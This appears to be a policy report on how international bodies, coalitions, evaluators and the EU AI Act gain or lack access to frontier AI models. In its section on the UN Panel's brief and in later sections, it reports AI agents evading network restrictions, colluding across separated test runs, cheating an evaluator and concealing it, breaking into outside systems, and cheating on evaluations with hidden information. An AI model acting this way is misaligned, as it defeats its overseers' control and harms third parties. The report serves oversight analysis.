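The American coalition focuses more on protecting technology than on assessing it. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI depends on. Its first summit produced a nonbinding declaration, which had 24 signatories, including the European Union, after a second summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. A coalition can include a partner like Taiwan more easily than a UN body can. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no seat in the UN, and it endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

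Ten of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU and several members that had joined in June did not. According to the State Department's announcement in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agreed to set up working groups, with five proposed:

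- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- security and resilience of AI

Officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The group on security and resilience is the most likely to deal with the behaviour of frontier models. But its name could also describe a group that only protects data centres from intruders, and the announcement gives it no power to test anything.

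The declaration's definitions matter more for outside examiners. Sensitive technologies include knowledge as well as goods and software. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the term covers technologies whose acquisition would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The signatories also stressed cooperation in enforcing their rules against "undue access, influence, or control". The drafters were plainly thinking of thieves and smugglers, not international assessors. But training records are sensitive knowledge, and if a body with Chinese or Russian staff asked for them, a reluctant government could argue that granting the request would be undue access.

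China objected at once. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and criticised "exclusive groupings". Her complaint would be more convincing if WAICO had shown any sign of sharing what Chinese developers know about their models. Still, keeping technology from outsiders is a declared purpose of Pax Silica and only a possible side effect of WAICO.

Membership in Pax Silica hasn't protected its partners from American controls. The day after Singapore signed the declaration, Washington announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips there and to four other countries, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the aim was to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres abroad. Britain was already a member in June, according to The National's *US expands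 Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but it lost early access to new American models in September. Washington chose to restore that access in October, though no coalition rule required it to.

### The G7 and trusted partners

Since the suspension of Fable 5, American allies have wanted to know whether they can count on access to American models. At the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, specialists said that many Pax Silica signatories were seeking reassurance. The United States could respond with a list of trusted partners whose companies and testing institutes would keep their access when it restricts a model for everyone else.

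The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, would be a natural place to agree on such a list. Its leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, the AI discussions beyond child safety centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders adopted nine declarations, but the published summaries don't include an agreement on trusted partners. Nine days later, the US government used that phrase for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

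A workable arrangement would have to specify which models each partner can access and for what purpose, as well as who the partners are. A government might trust an ally's banks to use a released model but not want the ally's testers to see an unreleased one. Washington is most likely to cut off access in an emergency, so the partners would also have to agree on whether access continues during one and who decides when it is over.

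An international body would depend most on whether the agreement lets a partner pass on what it learns. Governments that share secrets commonly forbid the recipient to share them further without permission. If the UK institute tested an American model on that condition, it could not give the results to the UN Panel without permission. Adding more trusted partners could therefore improve model testing without making the Panel better informed.

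The G7 also has a more open scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks. Digital ministers updated the reporting framework in May, and there are efforts to get its users to adopt the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. The leaders' texts in Évian did not mention the process, which is a pity because any outside body can use reports that companies have already agreed to publish.

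### Substitute or preparation

The argument that these talks and coalitions replace multilateral oversight rests mostly on incentives. Once Washington and Beijing can warn each other, each depends less on an international body for its own safety. They can also cite the dialogue as proof that responsible governments are already dealing with the danger, even though the other 191 UN members take no part in it and have no right to see its records.

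The Shenzhen meeting also raises the worry that talks can go on indefinitely without producing anything. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted after the summit, thought Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Kuo was judging the whole relationship, not just AI, and Taiwan has reason to distrust Beijing. But six months of summit diplomacy had by then produced an AI channel that did not yet work. Either government can still use unfinished talks as a convenient reason to tell the UN to wait.

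An international body probably could not examine frontier models without some prior agreement between the United States and China, which build nearly all of them. The specialists at the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US–China cooperation on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told Brookings that he expected US–China talks to stay at the forefront of the global dialogue because the two countries have the most to gain and lose. He also doubted that international organisations could keep pace with the technology when national governments were struggling to do so.

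Graylin and colleagues give the most practical version of this argument. They report a proposal, made at a session in Shanghai, that countries keep their own laws but agree on a common classification of incidents, a reporting format and thresholds for urgency. Countries could later share test suites and recognize each other's results. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep encounters between their ships and aircraft from escalating. Both countries expected to remain adversaries, and the agreement did not require them to trust each other.

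The 1972 agreement is a better precedent for the bilateral channel than for international oversight. It helped two navies avoid accidents, but it did not let anyone inspect a ship, and it was useful without becoming a universal body. A US–China channel could likewise work well for decades and prevent a dangerous misunderstanding while giving third countries no information.

Secrecy may even help such a channel work. An American official is more likely to admit to a Chinese counterpart that a model has escaped control if the admission will not soon appear in a UN report. Requiring the two governments to forward every notice could make them send fewer or vaguer ones. This is a good reason to keep urgent warnings private at first, but a weak reason to keep the definitions and test methods private, since publishing those would embarrass neither side.

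Coalition membership doesn't seem to determine a government's view of multilateral oversight. The National lists Finland and Norway as members of Pax Silica, and both have called for a new international institution on AI. Brazil joined WAICO, and Guterres, who wants a UN framework, attended its signing. Most governments appear to be joining whatever forums are open to them, which is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows which ones will matter.

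On present evidence, the bilateral talks have neither replaced international oversight nor prepared the way for it. The channel was not working in mid-November, and the UN had no access to models that it could have displaced. Neither government has said it would pass anything from the talks on to an international body. Still, the argument that the talks are a substitute for international oversight is the better guide to American intentions, because Trump and Kratsios rejected global governance in the same week that the administration embraced talks with Beijing. The evidence is more mixed for China, which says it wants both the talks and global governance.

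### What an international body could build on

The US–China dialogue could help an outside body while giving up little by publishing its definition of an incident and its severity scale. The UN Panel could then sort public incidents the same way, and other governments could adopt the categories for their own warnings. Later, the two governments could release summaries of past notices that give the type of system, the harm and whether the developer contained it. Comparing how models behave would also require the test methods and at least some of the results. Neither country would have to hand over model weights for any of this.

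WAICO would first have to make clear who governs it and whether it will test anything. After that, it could contribute most by sharing test results from Chinese models, with enough detail for others to repeat the tests on open weights. To go beyond released models, it would need Beijing's permission for developers to answer questions from outsiders, which the other members cannot give, however many join.

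A G7 arrangement for trusted partners would need a clause allowing testers to publish a cleared summary of their findings, or at least to give one to the UN Panel. Otherwise, the Panel would have only the companies' voluntary reports.

Pax Silica could start by stating that an agreed assessment by an international body does not count as undue access. It may also collect data that the other arrangements lack. According to Tanner and colleagues, the State Department is offering grants of $1 million to $50 million for work that includes a platform to check the origin of chips and AI equipment and speed them through customs, with a pilot planned in Panama's ports. The platform is meant to help trade, but its records could also show where large numbers of chips went. Inspectors could use these records to check a country's declared data centres if the coalition agreed to share them and the chips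 had passed through its members' ports.

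## Scientists, companies and national institutes as indirect channels

So far, neither the US–China dialogue nor the new coalitions are known to pass any information on frontier models to the UN, and the UN cannot demand any. It still learns a fair amount through indirect channels, which are routes by which an international body gets information without a right of access. Scientists compile what companies and outside testers have published, company heads come to New York to speak, and national testing institutes release some of their results. In each case, somebody outside the UN decides what to pass on and can stop at any time.

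### The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

The UN Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, is the best example so far of what scientists can find out for an international body. It covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing these agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got round restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

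Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. The company engaged two outside groups to assess the agents' behaviour: METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Both published their findings in late August.

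The Panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Its information about what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems must have come from OpenAI or METR, since outsiders had no other way to see the records. For the break-in at Hugging Face, that company was a second source. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* relays the brief's figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, which METR had reported in August. To explain how training can produce goals that developers did not intend, the Panel used wider research on problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task properly.

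There is no sign that the Panel saw anything unpublished. Its summary of its sources mentions no private logs or interviews with OpenAI's staff. Some members may have had informal conversations, which the Panel's mandate allows, but the main findings don't depend on them.

METR saw unpublished records, but its review was narrow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted beforehand that the review would be brief and cover a specific set of questions, and that METR had explicitly said this was not a root-cause investigation. OpenAI decided what METR could see, METR selected what to report, and the Panel worked from the result. The Panel could not check whether OpenAI's records were complete, what behaviour the agents' training had rewarded, whether similar things had happened in runs that METR did not examine, or whether OpenAI's repairs worked.

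The missing training records matter most because the brief's central argument depends on them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, offers two interpretations of the incident. The ordinary one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

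The public record supports the first interpretation well. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's list of failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The record also supports part of the second interpretation, since the agents did hide their cheating. But to show that training caused this, a researcher would need to see how OpenAI rewarded the agents and, ideally, train similar agents differently and compare them. The agents' immediate purpose is also open to argument. The Panel described their goal as cheating on an evaluation and concealing the evidence, while METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. The two accounts are compatible, but a researcher would need the full logs to judge how well they fit together.

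The Panel mostly limited its claims to what its evidence supported. It separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. By its definition, a loss of control is severe when people can no longer dependably steer an autonomous system, limit what it does or shut it down, and it gave no probability or date for such an event. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks, but made no recommendations.

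The brief gave governments few new facts, but it did give them an account from a source other than a company or a rival state. The Panel produced it less than four weeks after METR's report, which is very quick for a UN body. No government, including Washington, could edit it. The Panel published it as an advance unedited version and can revise it if OpenAI releases more information.

A group of US state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, and a House subcommittee requested a briefing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. These authorities have legal powers to follow up if a company is slow to answer, whereas Guterres could only encourage experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes "to engage" further with the Panel's work.

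The Panel's American and Chinese members serve in a personal capacity and don't give it a private channel to either government. A professor in Shanghai may know a lot about how Chinese laboratories test their models, but can share only what the laboratories, the professor's employer and Chinese law allow. Two Americans took part in a panel that criticised an American company, but this doesn't imply that the US government accepts the criticism.

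### Reviews of published research

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies even more heavily on other people's work when it surveys the whole field. Its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026 covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

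Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, highlighted the Panel's finding that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill without rigorous independent assessment of the kind common in medicine and aviation. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the Panel warns about developers testing their own systems but bases many of its own claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

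The objection is fair, but the Panel can't avoid the problem entirely, because developers produce much of the research on their own models. It could at least mark which results come only from the developer and which outsiders have repeated. Tucker and colleagues also noted that the report presents a broad consensus, states that no member endorses every point, and doesn't declare members' interests. Readers therefore can't tell which experts doubted a company's figures, or whether those who accepted them had ties to the company.

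The International AI Safety Report, an older and separate project, also depends on published work. The British government commissioned it, and Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts write it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2025).

The International AI Safety Report has its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, so the staff who support its authors work in the same organisation as people who have tested unreleased models. This may help the authors ask better questions. But the report synthesises evidence that readers can check, and the institute could not simply hand over confidential results for it.

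The International AI Safety Report can include important information when companies choose to disclose it. Its October 2025 update reported that several developers had added safeguards to their newest models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The update could include this because the developers had announced it. A company that ran the same tests but disclosed nothing would not have appeared in the update.

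Reviews of published work also go out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had started issuing updates because a yearly report could not keep up. Even the update reported that leading systems could complete over 60% of a set of real software engineering problems, when the figure had passed 70% by the time of publication.

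The United States backed the first full edition but not the second, published in February 2026. Time magazine reported the decision and cited Bengio, who said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. China was among the countries that supported the second edition. The American decision reduced the report's political weight somewhat but deprived it of little information, since the authors could still read everything American companies published. They would have lost more information if the United States had refused to share test results with them, but there is no public record of such a refusal.

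Bengio's two expert groups review much of the same literature, so it is easy to overcount the evidence when they agree. If both find that a danger is growing, their agreement is useful to a government, but it does not amount to two independent tests.

### Company heads at the Security Council

Two days after the Panel's brief came out, Bengio briefed the Security Council along with the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue). Company heads can tell diplomats things that no outside scientist knows, but they also decide what to leave out, and the Council has no engineers to check what they say.

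They mostly offered advice. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests for misuse and loss of control. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify whether others were keeping their commitments.

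A state can't verify a commitment about an unreleased model unless somebody it trusts can examine that model, so Amodei's last proposal in effect asked governments to build a system that would open his own company to outsiders. In the published accounts of the meeting, however, neither Amodei nor Altman offered the Council's members a model, test results or logs.

Delangue made the most specific request, suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. The Panel lacked such traces for OpenAI's agents. A workable rule would need to let companies remove customers' data and delay releasing details about security weaknesses.

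Bengio told the Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. That was presumably his own view, since the Panel does not make recommendations.

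The company heads also made claims about their own work. Altman said that OpenAI had once slowed development unilaterally over safety concerns, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Amodei said that AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, and that another year or two of progress, perhaps less, would be enough to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in data centres. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). The Council could not check how much code the models wrote or what would count as "necessary".

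One of Amodei's examples, a newly announced molecular discovery by Anthropic that might lead to a gene-editing tool, was disputed almost immediately. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Anthropic's model Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The dispute became public because other scientists had worked on the same system. A claim about an internal safety test would rarely face such well-informed critics.

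Delangue's testimony was the most valuable as evidence because he spoke for the victim and did not depend on OpenAI's account. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he said Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model, one that had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, for that reason. An American developer would have had little reason to volunteer this. But Delangue had interests too, since his company hosts open-source models, and he urged the Council to support wider use of open-source tools.

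DeepSeek and Moonshot were also due to brief the Council but apparently did not speak. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, had cautioned that plans could change at the last minute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not planning to attend. On the day of the meeting, another Reuters report in the same paper, *AI leaders to brief UN*, listed only Bengio and the three executives. A Chinese-language report afterwards by Xinhua, China's state news agency, named the same four as invited speakers. Xinhua would hardly have left out a Chinese company that had addressed the Council. Either firm may have sent a written statement. There is no public explanation for their apparent absence.

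Their absence gave the Council a lopsided picture. The heads of leading Chinese developers have rarely spoken in public about AI deceiving people or escaping control, according to The Straits Times, whereas American executives often do. American companies had also disclosed embarrassing incidents. A body that relies on such disclosures will find the most problems in the country whose companies admit the most, even if laboratories elsewhere have the same problems. This is a good argument for common reporting rules, since without them a company that reports honestly may look more dangerous than one that keeps silent.

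### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed third-party evaluators. Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see how a model behaves during training and internal use, long before its release. The value of the pledges will depend on who picks the evaluators, what they may publish, and whether a company can remove them after an unwelcome finding.

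METR's recent review of Anthropic gives some idea of how this might work. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and its own estimates of how fast its models were improving, and let METR interview its researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review was separate from the September commitment and began well before it, but called the review a good illustration of why evaluators are useful, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

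METR studied whether progress at Anthropic was speeding up and how much of any change was due to AI itself. Its staff analysed internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It thought AI assistance explained much of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a wide range for the speed-up, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

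Nobody could have reached this estimate from released models alone, because the most recent progress was in unreleased ones. METR therefore had far greater access than the UN Panel has ever had. METR published its conclusions, so the Panel can use them in the annual report it is due to present in May 2027.

The evidence behind them is harder to use. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

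METR negotiated a partial remedy. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk. These terms appear in a German version of METR's summary in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* on uncutnews.ch, an unreliable site, but they fit what McCandlish and METR said elsewhere. Such a clause at least lets readers know where the gaps are. Without it, a company could hide its redactions and make a weak report look complete.

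A UN expert reading METR's estimate has to decide how far to trust the group's judgement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models, so it would lose a good deal if a developer stopped inviting it. That doesn't mean METR softens its findings, and its November report was unflattering to a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace. A second group with access to the unredacted version could settle some of the doubt without publishing anything that would help Anthropic's competitors.

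### What national institutes can pass on

A national institute has a government behind it, so it can protect secrets and hire people with security clearances more easily than a nonprofit can. The UK AI Security Institute is the most useful one for an international body, because it has tested many American models before release and publishes some of its findings. But it has no legal power to demand a model, so each test depends on the developer's willingness. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 that governments could test their models, and the British government has since signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

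The developer usually keeps the weights and gives the testers an account, sometimes for a version with weaker safeguards. The institute then runs its own tasks, many of them private, and reports its findings so that the developer can fix problems before release. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to break through its safeguards. They published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 a month later.

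An international body receives only the published part of such work. The developer may object to releasing commercial details. The institute also has reasons to withhold material, since a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous biological task could help the next person who tries it, and published test questions soon end up in training data. The Panel may learn that a model performed well on biology tasks without learning which ones or how close it came to being dangerous. The general result may be enough for most policy decisions, but not for a scientist who wants to compare two institutes' findings.

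The international network of institutes was meant to make such comparisons easier. Its first joint test, in late 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the work, which covered general knowledge, several languages, and whether the model made up details that were not in a text it had been given. A second exercise tested how well safeguards worked in ten languages. In 2025 the members went on to test whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or carried out cyber tasks.

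The members used models that were already available, so the exercises revealed no company's unreleased work. They mainly tested the institutes' own evaluation methods. If two institutes give the same model the same task and get different scores, the cause may be a small difference in wording, language or settings. International bodies need to know how much scores can vary for such reasons before they rely on any one country's results. The UN Panel can use this work without permission from Washington or a developer.

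In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the US centre had done six months earlier. The change fits the network's technical focus, and it probably made it easier for the United States to remain an active member while opposing global governance. The United States has continued to participate under Trump, as it did under Biden, but the network doesn't ask it to hand over anything confidential.

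China's absence weakens the network more than the new name does. Members can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but they have no shared arrangement for asking Chinese developers about training or unreleased versions. Chinese testers don't take part in the joint exercises either. If a Chinese institute calls a model safe and a British one disagrees, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the two used different methods or reached different conclusions from the same evidence. A joint test of a released Chinese model would be an easy first step, and neither side would have to reveal secrets.

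### When voluntary access stops

A company can weaken any of these channels without closing it. It can publish only the tests its model passed, invite evaluators to study one danger but not another, or give them so little time that they find nothing. Outsiders then see a reassuring report and a company that appears cooperative. To interpret the report, readers need to know which model the evaluators tested and when, what they asked for and did not get, and who could remove passages.

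Complete withdrawal of access is easier to notice, at least when the tester discloses it. When the UK institute's director told Parliament about Mythos 5.1, other governments learned that no foreign institute had tested the model before its release. An institute that stayed silent to protect its relationship with a company would leave them to assume that testing had gone ahead as usual. Governments can also stop access after a release, as the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, which would prevent scientists from repeating a result as planned.

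Independent reports fill some of these gaps. Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's consent to give its account, and Australia did not need it to disclose that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database. Evaluators who keep the right to publish can also reveal findings that a company would not publicize. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by using hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In another 2026 assessment, METR examined risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, which makes it harder for any one company to present its own practice as normal.

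These reports have limits. A victim can describe an attack on its own systems but not dangerous behaviour that never left a laboratory. METR's comparison of four companies included no Chinese developer. There are also too few independent evaluators. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers. METR supplied evidence on the Hugging Face incident and the pace of work at Anthropic, so if it made a mistake or lost its access, the UN Panel would have few other groups to turn to.

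## The European Union's legal power to examine models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission's AI Office legal powers over models sold in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from developers, require them to open a model for testing, and fine them if they refuse. METR and the UK institute, by contrast, can examine a model only if its developer invites them. No other international body is known to have a legal right of access to frontier models.

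The EU could create this right because it differs from a worldwide organisation in three ways. Its regulations bind companies directly in all 27 member states and its courts enforce them, whereas a UN resolution addresses governments. The EU also controls entry to a market of about 450 million people, so a company that defies it may lose customers. Finally, the United States and China could lobby over the Act but could not block it, because they had no vote. In the UN, the governments that host the developers help write the mandate of any body that might examine them.

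The European Commission's authority covers only what developers offer in Europe. The Commission cannot give orders to the American or Chinese government, and it has little power over a developer with no European customers.

### From a question to a fine

The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents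 among the risks.

An examination will usually begin with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask for the documentation a developer must keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The EU's scientific panel of 60 experts can ask the Commission to send a request but cannot send one itself.

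*Article 92*, in the same European Commission edition, allows the Commission to test a model if the information the developer provided was insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel. A systemic-risk test does not depend on an earlier request for information, so a developer cannot delay it by responding slowly. The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before any test, but it does not need the board's consent.

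The European Commission can get close to the highest level of access to a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Testers may also inspect and change the state of the system while they use it, and they may receive every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging during the tests, which would keep the company from learning the test questions. None of the regulation's articles mentions visits to a developer's premises, although examining the hosting infrastructure might require them.

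The AI Office can do the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership or staff the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who got their experience by working with developers. A developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

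Experts must keep what they learn confidential, so the EU's access does not automatically help any other international body. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* names Yoshua Bengio as a member of the scientific panel. If he examined a model for the Commission, he could not share his findings with the UN Panel, which he co-chairs, unless the Commission had made them public.

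Under *Article 93*, also in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, or that it reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, a developer can be fined for refusing one, or for withholding information or access. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

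Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness, but few of those are still frontier models. The Act does not cover military uses, as the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, acknowledged in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

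### Models that are not on the European market

The access right is weakest for unreleased models. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The duties apply once the developer releases the model, according to the recital in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024). On a plain reading, the Commission therefore cannot demand access to a finished but unreleased model just because it might be dangerous.

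Whether the EU's AI Act covers testing became a practical question over the summer, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes such testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico notes that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

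One weakness in the official's argument is that the Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agents escape has not supplied them to anybody. The Commission may have a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe. If one of those models was involved in an escape, or if the escape revealed a general failure in how the company assesses risk, the Commission could treat that as a breach without claiming that the test was a release.

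Models that a company uses only internally raise a similar difficulty. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the evaluation company Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) found four readings of the Act that would cover these models, along with several objections, chiefly the exemptions for research. The Act's recitals exclude a model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products might not qualify for this exclusion. No court has ruled on the point.

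The Commission can learn something about unreleased models indirectly, by asking about the safety practices behind a model on sale. But a developer can keep a model outside the Act's main duties by not offering it in Europe. The Commission has the least right to demand access to models like Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States had in September, even though an assessor would most want to examine them.

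### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had reported on the requests by 26 August.

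The companies probably had to answer the requests, even though they were called "simple" requests. According to Mondaq, a simple request is voluntary when it concerns certain AI systems, meaning products built on a model. For the models themselves, Article 91 provides for only one kind of request and says that the developer "shall supply" the information.

AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission did not name. They were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and some were Chinese, Arab48 reports. Many may not have been asked about dangerous capabilities. According to Mondaq, these were companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. A separate set of questions, on security, outside testing and monitoring after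 release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, though it is unclear how many. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relayed that some leading developers received nothing in August because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

The Commission's public tone hardened in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

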